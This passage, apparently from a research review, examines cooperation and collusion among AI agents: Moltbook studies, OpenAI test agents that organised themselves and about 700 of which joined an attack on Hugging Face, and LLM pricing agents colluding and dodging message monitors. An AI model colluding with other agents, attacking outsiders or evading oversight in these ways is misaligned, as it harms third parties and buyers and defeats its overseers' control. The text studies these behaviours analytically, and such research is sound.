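It is also unclear how many people owned these agents. The security firm Wiz found about 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million accounts, or 88 each. But Zerhoudi and colleagues found nearly 107,000 X accounts linked to agents, almost all of them with a single agent, and concluded that there were no bot farms. This does not follow, because one person can open many X accounts. Most of the linked accounts had no profile picture or description, and at least half had no followers, as one would expect if people had created them just to register agents.

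### Telling agents from people

In its first days, Moltbook became famous for posts in which agents claimed to be conscious, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and declared humanity obsolete. Many people took these posts as signs of an emerging machine culture. But a security flaw let people post as any agent, and some widely shared screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on the site.

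In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to identify human influence from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its schedule should post at regular intervals, while an owner who tells it to post immediately disrupts the pattern. Li measured this by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An agent with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours scores about 0.2. An agent with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 14.5 hours has the same average gap but scores about 1.5.

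Li classified agents with scores below 0.5 as autonomous and those with scores above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six famous themes to the first agents to post about them, and none of these agents looked clearly autonomous. The posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency began with agents that posted at irregular times. A fourth theme, in which agents wrote fondly of "my human", echoed a phrase in Moltbook's instructions.

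The main check on this method was a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which every agent had to log in again. Li gives two accounts of what followed. In one, irregular agents returned first because regular agents had to wait for their owners to notice the shutdown. In the other, regular agents returned first because they needed no help from their owners. The figures supporting each account cover different periods and might both be right, but the explanations contradict each other.

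Irregular timing can also be a sign of automation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still on the site at the end of their study. One had performed almost 59,000 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which no person could do by hand. They concluded that scripts were working in bursts. Their measure differs slightly from Li's because it includes comments as well as posts. Even so, Li's percentages are a poor estimate of how many agents were autonomous, because an irregular agent may be running a script and a regular one may be posting exactly what its owner told it to. The evidence about the famous screenshots is still a good reason to distrust the early reports.

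### Crowds without conversations

Moltbook's activity resembles that of human communities in some ways. De Marzo and colleagues found that a few posts attracted enormous attention while most attracted little. Interest also faded at a rate similar to that in human communities, with a ten-hour-old post receiving comments about a tenth as fast as a one-hour-old post. But upvotes increased less with comments than they do on Reddit, where a discussion with twice as many comments typically has about twice as many upvotes. On Moltbook, it had only about 73% more.

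Such patterns can arise without cooperation. De Marzo and colleagues attribute them to copying, in which agents follow majorities and go where others have gone. If agents are twice as likely to comment on a post that has twice as many comments, a few posts will pull far ahead even if no agent tries to help another. Ranking the site's feed by votes can strengthen this effect.

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) looked for changes in individual agents and found very few. The average subject of posts soon stabilized, but agents barely changed what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they talked to. No agent stayed influential for long, and the community never reached a stable consensus about which members mattered.

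The two studies are compatible if agents copied where others commented but not what they said. Collective patterns can form without agreement, as rush hours do on motorways. The periods studied may also matter, since Li and colleagues published in February, while De Marzo and colleagues covered eight months.

Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the first 40 days. In 91.4% of the discussions, the agent that started the thread never commented in it. In 85.6%, no comment received a reply. When one agent responded to another, the second agent responded to the first in only 3.3% of pairs, compared with 22–60% on human platforms. An automatic classifier found no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and what they were replying to. With so few return visits and replies, agents could hardly have used the direct reciprocity that sustains cooperation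 in repeated games.

Changes to Moltbook's instruction files provided a rough test of the shared-instructions explanation. The files had always encouraged agents to upvote good posts, but a redesign around 1 March made voting a step in the checklist. The share of comments with upvotes then rose from 4.4% to 4.8%. The new version also told agents not to post just because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that agents follow explicit steps and hard limits but mostly ignore general advice.

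The evidence only partly supports this conclusion. Instructions clearly affected how much agents posted, but the changes did not produce conversations. The new checklist also made replying to comments on an agent's own posts the top priority, but the share of discussions that the original author joined fell slightly, from 13.1% to 12.7%. The data covered only four days after the redesign, so a later effect is possible. An earlier limit allowed new agents 20 comments on their first day, but their average fell from about 29 to less than one, so something else must have contributed, perhaps the end of a flood of comments a few days before.

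### What the 6.7% success rate measures

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, report that agents on Moltbook succeeded in only 6.7% of their attempts to solve problems together. The paper first appeared in March under the names of Yee and Sharma. They obtained the figure as follows:

1. They took 60,045 technical discussions from the site's first three weeks.
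2. They kept those with at least three agents, at least five comments, a technical keyword and a duration of at least 30 minutes. Only 164 remained, or about one in 370.
3. They gave each discussion a score from 0 to 1. Code was worth up to 0.3, the length and tone of the comments 0.3, tests for the code 0.2, and valid Python syntax 0.2.
4. They counted a score of 0.5 or more as a success. Eleven of the 164 discussions reached it.

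A discussion without code could score at most 0.3, so it counted as a failure even if the agents had solved the problem in words. A discussion with valid Python could pass even if the code did nothing useful. Nobody checked whether the agents had solved the problem or had been trying to solve one together. The figure therefore shows how often long technical discussions contained plausible code, which is a poor measure of cooperation.

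Yee and Koh also compared the 164 discussions with threads of similar length in which a single agent had worked alone. The group discussions scored 0.88 standard deviations lower, which suggests that working together made the results worse, although Yee and Koh acknowledge that the groups may have been discussing harder problems. Successful discussions had an average of 21 agents, compared with 9.4 in the others, but this may only mean that larger groups had more chances to post some code.

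### Two groups that organised themselves

In two episodes in 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately began to cooperate. In May and June, agents given timed web-lookup questions wrote about 18,000 posts to share answers and techniques, according to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. In July, about 1,200 agents taking a test of hacking skills exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that some agents assigned work to others, which often delegated parts of it. The agents developed signals for claiming and stopping shared work, but still sometimes came into conflict. After cases of impersonation, they devised a way to sign messages cryptographically so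 that others could verify the sender. Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI to analyse the records, and caution that the AI may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated.

### Whether a shared task explains the difference

Agents on Moltbook had a place to talk but no common task, while the OpenAI agents had similar tasks and found their own ways to talk. This suggests that agents cooperate when they share a task whose outcome matters to their goals, and that a meeting place alone is not enough. A helpful reply on Moltbook did nothing for the agent that wrote it. In the July episode, many agents had tests that were impossible to pass in the intended way, so a discovery by one could help hundreds of others.

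However, a shared task explains why help was valuable, but not why any agent gave it. Gnutella's users all wanted files too, but most shared none. An OpenAI agent could likewise have read the others' discoveries without sharing its own. Wijk and colleagues give two reasons why agents joined the attack, only the first of which depends on the task. The agents expected the joint research to be broadly useful, and they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

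Some agents risked failing their own tests to run experiments for the group. They often gave up little by helping, because the agents that recruited them looked for ones with little of their budget left. At least one recruiter argued that the agent it was addressing had no score left to lose.

Experiments with smaller teams show that a shared task does not guarantee good teamwork. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested teams of older, smaller models on group exercises. The teams did at least as well as their average member but worse than their best one, even when the instructions identified the expert and told the others to defer to it.

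*Beyond Division of Labor* (2026) removed assigned roles, such as planner and executor, from agents solving mathematics problems together. All the agents gave their own final answers in at most 12% of first rounds with roles, and in at least 84.6% without them. The new instructions also asked each agent for its current best answer, so the agents may have just been following them. Still, sharing a problem did not lead them to divide up the work, possibly because each agent could attempt the whole problem alone. Many of the July agents, by contrast, had concluded that they could not pass their tests without help.

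Moltbook also differed from the July episode in several other ways, any of which might explain the result:

| | Moltbook | OpenAI agents in July |
|---|---|---|
| Task | None in common | Similar tests, many of them impossible |
| Model | Each owner's choice, usually unrecorded | About 95% ran on one research model |
| Developer | Several | OpenAI |
| Instructions | A common checklist, plus each owner's own | Similar for all agents |
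| Working time | Short, scheduled visits | Several days for many agents |

Sharing a model could make cooperation easier, because copies are likely to understand one another's messages and reach similar decisions. Most models in the experiment by Kundu and colleagues cooperated when told that their partner decided much as they did. Some of the July agents also formed teams with agents that had the same test, which they called exact duplicates. But sharing a model does not guarantee cooperation, as the cheating in Erlei and Meub's market showed. It may not be necessary, because about 5% of the July agents ran on a different OpenAI model.

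Those agents still had the same developer, and training may have encouraged them to help. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, but Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether this explained what happened. If training was the cause, the agents were applying a learned habit where nobody wanted it, so their cooperation was unplanned but not fully spontaneous. This would still fall short of what the argument from shared training requires, because learning to work in a team does not give an agent the same goals as agents it has never worked with.

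Similar instructions can explain why many agents had the same idea independently. For example, the agent that started the main exchange in July did not know that others had already begun one elsewhere. Similar instructions do less to explain the division of labour, in which agents did different things because others asked them to. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent. However, they may have treated its messages as orders, like any other instructions.

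The two cases therefore fit the shared-task explanation but do not establish it. They also provide little evidence about agents that never joined in. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in July, but Wijk and colleagues studied only the roughly 1,200 that had found the others.

A better test would give every agent a place to talk and separately vary whether the agents share a task and whether they run on one developer's models or several. If sharing a task matters most, agents from different developers should cooperate on a shared task, and copies of one model with unrelated tasks should mostly ignore one another. If training matters most, the copies should help one another even with nothing to gain.

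## Collusion: cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Collusion is cooperation among some agents at the expense of others who are not party to it. For example, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 divided the work and shared what they learned, at Hugging Face's expense. Because the definition depends on who loses, agents can collude by the same means that produce welcome cooperation. Most research on collusion concerns sellers that keep their prices high, because the loss to buyers is easy to measure.

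### Two shops and a hundred buyers

Suppose two shops sell the same bicycle lock, which costs each shop 4, and each shop has an agent that sets its price at either 10 or 8. In every round, 100 buyers each buy one lock from the cheaper shop, or split equally between the two if the prices match. The table shows profits per round.

| Shop A (rows), shop B (columns) | Charge 10 | Charge 8 |
|---|---|---|
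| Charge 10 | 300, 300 | 0, 400 |
| Charge 8 | 400, 0 | 200, 200 |

When both shops charge 10, each sells 50 locks at a profit of 6 per lock, making 300. A shop that undercuts its rival by charging 8 makes only 4 per lock but sells all 100, making 400. If both charge 8, each makes 200. Charging 8 is better whatever the other shop does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the high price is the cooperative choice. If each agent charges 10 until the other undercuts it, and 8 from then on, the same calculation as for repeated promises shows that the high price holds if the continuation probability is at least (400 − 300) ÷ (400 − 200) = 0.5.

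The bicycle workshop and the collector needed the same 0.5 to keep their promises to each other, but their cooperation made nobody else worse off. The shops' entire gain is the extra 200 their buyers pay each round, 1,000 instead of 800. Some real buyers would go without a lock at the higher price, and buyers would then lose more than the shops gained. Anything that makes repeated dealings more likely, or a betrayal easier to notice, helps the two shops collude as much as it helps the workshop and the collector cooperate.

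### Agreement, strategy or coincidence

Two sellers can arrive at the same high price in several ways. In an explicit agreement, they tell each other what they will charge. In tacit collusion, they exchange no messages, but each keeps its price high because it expects the other to retaliate against a cut. In parallel pricing, each sets its price without considering the other. For example, both might add 150% to their costs.

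The buyers pay 200 extra in every case, but the law treats the cases differently. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, notes that antitrust law generally requires an agreement, so it may not apply to sellers that never communicated. Researchers often use "collusion" more broadly. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, include any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without being designed to. A finding of "algorithmic collusion" may therefore describe parallel pricing.

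A hard case is two shops whose agents run on the same model and both charge 10 without having exchanged a message. The model may have learned that 10 is a normal price for a lock, so each copy would charge it even if it knew nothing about the other shop. Each agent may instead expect a copy of itself to make the same choice, like several of the models Kundu and colleagues tested with similarity scores. It would then compare 300 with 200 and choose 10, without any threat. Or each agent may want to avoid a price war.

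An investigator with access to the agents could rerun them with one detail changed. An agent that still charges 10 when it cannot see its rival's prices is probably following a habit. One that drops to 8 on learning that its rival runs on a different model was relying on their similarity. It is harder to tell whether a price war is part of collusion, because an ordinary competitor would also match a cut to 8. The sign of collusion is that the agent matches the cut but does not undercut its rival once the rival has returned to 10.

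Although buyers lose just as much when agents charge high prices out of habit, the agents are not colluding, because they are not cooperating. That would not hold if the developer had tuned the software to raise the joint profits of all the shops that use it. Rivals sometimes buy the same software. Harrington (2024) explains that petrol pricing is complicated enough to leave room for an outside developer, and many German stations adopted software from one such firm, a2i Systems.

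### Programs that learned by trial and error

Before language models, much of the evidence came from Q-learning. A Q-learning program starts with no knowledge of the market, tries out prices and keeps a running score of how well each one works after each combination of recent prices. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let such programs set prices for competing sellers. The programs consistently learned, without communicating, to charge more than the competitive price. They punished price cuts for a limited time and then gradually returned to cooperation, as expected in tacit collusion.

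Other researchers dispute this interpretation. Lee's review includes work showing that similar prices can arise because programs experiment too little and so never discover that a lower price would be more profitable. Q-learning also takes longer than most shops could spend experimenting on their customers. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted its Q-learning sellers as trained only when their preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 rounds.

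### Language models that set prices

Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent saw both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Each was instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. Each unit cost 1 to make, the competitive price was 1.47, and a price of 1.92 would have maximised the sellers' joint profit.

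The experimenters compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version warned against actions that "undermine profitability", and the other pointed out that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. Prices averaged 1.69 with the version that mentioned undercutting. The version that warned about profitability produced even higher prices and nearly the maximum joint profit, and a rerun of it in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 gave an average price of 1.79. A shop owner could raise prices with an innocent-looking sentence, and asking the model might not reveal the problem. When the experimenters asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude, it assured them it would not.

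Concern about price wars in the agents' notes partly explained their high prices. Fish and colleagues returned to earlier rounds, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and had it choose again. Its price rose by an average of 0.039, a real but small effect. The agents also responded weakly to each other's prices. Under the instructions that produced the highest prices, a rival's price cut of 0.10 was associated with a cut of only about 0.01 in the next round. This average may understate how agents would respond to a large cut, but it provides little evidence of strong retaliation.

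Lee tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest model from each of four developers, and ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 rounds. When all four sellers ran on the same model, Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would have brought, Gemini sellers 72%, DeepSeek sellers 24% and GPT sellers none. The GPT sellers gained nothing because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers away, not because they competed on price.

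Mixing the models did not reliably help buyers. Only markets with one seller of each model were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. In mixed markets, Gemini opened with the highest price and the others priced slightly below it, so it earned less than either Claude or DeepSeek. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. Habit could plausibly explain much of the high price, since Gemini's rivals had little reason to fear retaliation.

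Keppo and colleagues were more optimistic that differences between sellers could weaken collusion. They told some agents to value future profits and others to care only about the current round, and they hid the rival's past prices from some agents. They ran each condition ten times with a small DeepSeek-R1 model and five times with GPT-5 mini. The table shows average prices relative to the competitive level.

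| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | +10% | +36% |
| One unable to see its rival's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| One larger and one smaller model | +21% | Not tested |
| One language model, one Q-learning program | +2% to +8% | Not tested |
| Three patient agents | +36% | Not tested |
| Four patient agents | +11% | Not tested |
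| Five patient agents | +3% | Not tested |

Collusion should be harder with more sellers, because each gets a smaller share of the high price while the reward for undercutting stays the same. In the lock example, the necessary continuation probability rises from 0.5 with two shops to 0.75 with three and 0.875 with five. The results for four and five sellers fit this prediction, but three sellers raised prices more than two did. GPT-5 mini also kept prices far above the competitive level despite differences that nearly stopped DeepSeek-R1 from colluding. Conditions that disrupt collusion with one model may therefore have much less effect with a more capable one.

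### Sellers that can talk

These pricing experiments simulated buyers with an equation. Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, instead used language models as both buyers and sellers. In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an asking price. Five sellers with costs of $80 faced five buyers who valued each lot of metal at $100, so the competitive price was $90. Each auction lasted 30 rounds. The sellers could message one another in ten auctions but not in another ten.

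Sellers that could talk made more plans to coordinate, and their asking prices drew closer together. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without. But the sellers' total profit was lower with messages, $451 compared with $613, so they must have sold less. Buyers that can refuse to trade are some protection against a high price. The margins of error overlap for both price and profit, so the experiment is better evidence that the sellers tried to collude than that they succeeded.

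Agrawal and colleagues then had another language model read the sellers' messages. If it found clear collusion, all sellers could send only five characters at a time from then on. Some used symbols such as a downward arrow, but the average price fell to $86.24. When the sellers' instructions included a threat from the chief executive to decommission agents that failed to maintain healthy margins, monitoring barely changed the average price, which was $96.26 without it and $96.16 with it. However, the threat gave each seller its own reason to hold out for a higher price, so these prices may not have required cooperation.

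Buyers' agents can collude too. Fish and colleagues ran auctions in which two GPT-4 bidders valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. When the instructions stressed that higher bids are more likely to win, each bidder made an average profit of 0.6% of the item's value. When the instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, the bidders often bid well below the item's value and each averaged 11.5%, with the extra profit coming out of the auctioneer's revenue.

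### Evidence from real markets

A laboratory market leaves out much of what makes collusion difficult, such as changing costs, new sellers and managers who overrule their software. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their market is simple and lasts for a fixed time, and Keppo and colleagues add that language-model pricing is too recent for large-scale public data to exist. Still, Fish and colleagues list Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu among the firms that have started using generative AI pricing tools.

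Older software provides better field evidence. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. The stations did not announce when they adopted it, so the researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices. They estimate that margins rose by 9% at stations with local competitors but did not rise at monopoly stations. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software but rose by 28% if both did.

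If the software had simply been better at finding profitable prices, monopolists and lone adopters should have gained too. The pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. It does not establish whether the stations' programs were threatening each other or behaved similarly because they had the same developer, and it provides little evidence about language models. Still, it is evidence against the objection that pricing software can raise prices only in a laboratory.

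### Remedies and their side effects

A platform operator has more ways to prevent collusion than anyone in an open environment, where buyers and regulators have to detect it from outside. Several of these measures also weaken cooperation that everybody wants.

| Remedy | Closed environment | Open environment | Effect on wanted cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit messages between sellers | The operator can read or block them | Agents can talk elsewhere | Sellers cannot warn one another about fraud |
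| Shuffle partners | The operator decides who meets | Nobody can assign partners | Agents have less reason to keep promises |
| Hide names or past prices | The operator can withhold them | Agents can collect them independently | Cheats are harder to recognise |
| Audit prices and fine sellers | The operator sees every sale | Regulators need records from owners | Little, if the auditor judges costs correctly |
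| Bring in more sellers | The operator can admit or promote them | Anyone may enter | Little |

Audits discourage collusion by making the high price less profitable. Suppose the lock shops have a continuation probability of 0.8, and the operator fines a shop whenever an audit catches it charging 10. Charging 10 is no longer worthwhile if the average fine exceeds 60 per round, so an audit that catches the high price a quarter of the time needs a fine above 240. The auditor also has to know the shops' costs, because if a lock cost 6 instead of 4, a price of 10 would leave the same margin as a price of 8 does now. And the operator must be willing to audit, even though its 5% commission brings in 50 per round at the high price and only 40 at the low one.

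Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, compared remedies in a market like that of Fish and colleagues, using DeepSeek-V3.1. The average price was 1.73 when the instructions encouraged high prices. It fell to 1.58 when a warning told the agents that someone was monitoring the market, and to 1.51 when the experimenter deducted damages for overcharging from their profits. The agents saw the lower profits but did not know about the deductions. Adding a third seller that set random prices around the old competitive level lowered the average to 1.33, though part of that drop came from ordinary competition. Each result is based on only seven runs.

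Studies disagree about whether telling agents not to collude works. Keppo and colleagues gave patient GPT-5 mini agents this instruction, and prices fell almost to cost. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) found no reliable improvement from a written ban in a market where two sellers chose how much of each product to supply. Severe collusion occurred in half of the 90 runs without any rules. It fell to 5.6% when software examined public market results and imposed penalties from a published list. This study also included GPT-5 mini, so the choice of model alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Even if a ban works, an owner that profits from high prices has no reason to put one in its agent's instructions.

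Buyers in an open environment can look for another seller. A newcomer that charged 8 for locks while the others charged 10 would win all 100 buyers and earn 400 in its first round. But the results with three sellers suggest that it might instead charge 10 like the others.

Regulators can demand records and restrict what sellers learn about one another. The US Justice Department's settlement with the software company RealPage targeted the use of competitors' private data in pricing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues see their experiment with hidden prices as support for this approach, although GPT-5 mini agents still charged 42% above the competitive level when one of them could not see the other's past prices. Fish and colleagues quote a department official, Daniel Glad, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Assigning blame could still be awkward, because the seller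 that raises the price may profit less than those that follow it, as Gemini did in Lee's markets.

Shuffling partners is the clearest example of a remedy that can do harm. If it cut the chance of meeting the same partner again from 0.8 to 0.4, the shops could no longer sustain a price of 10, but the workshop and the collector would also start to break their promises. Hiding agents' names would cause similar trouble, because agents could not recognise and avoid cheats. An operator can limit the damage by hiding past prices only from competing sellers and keeping the records between buyers and sellers. This is much harder in an open environment, where a seller's agent can pose as a buyer and ask for the price.
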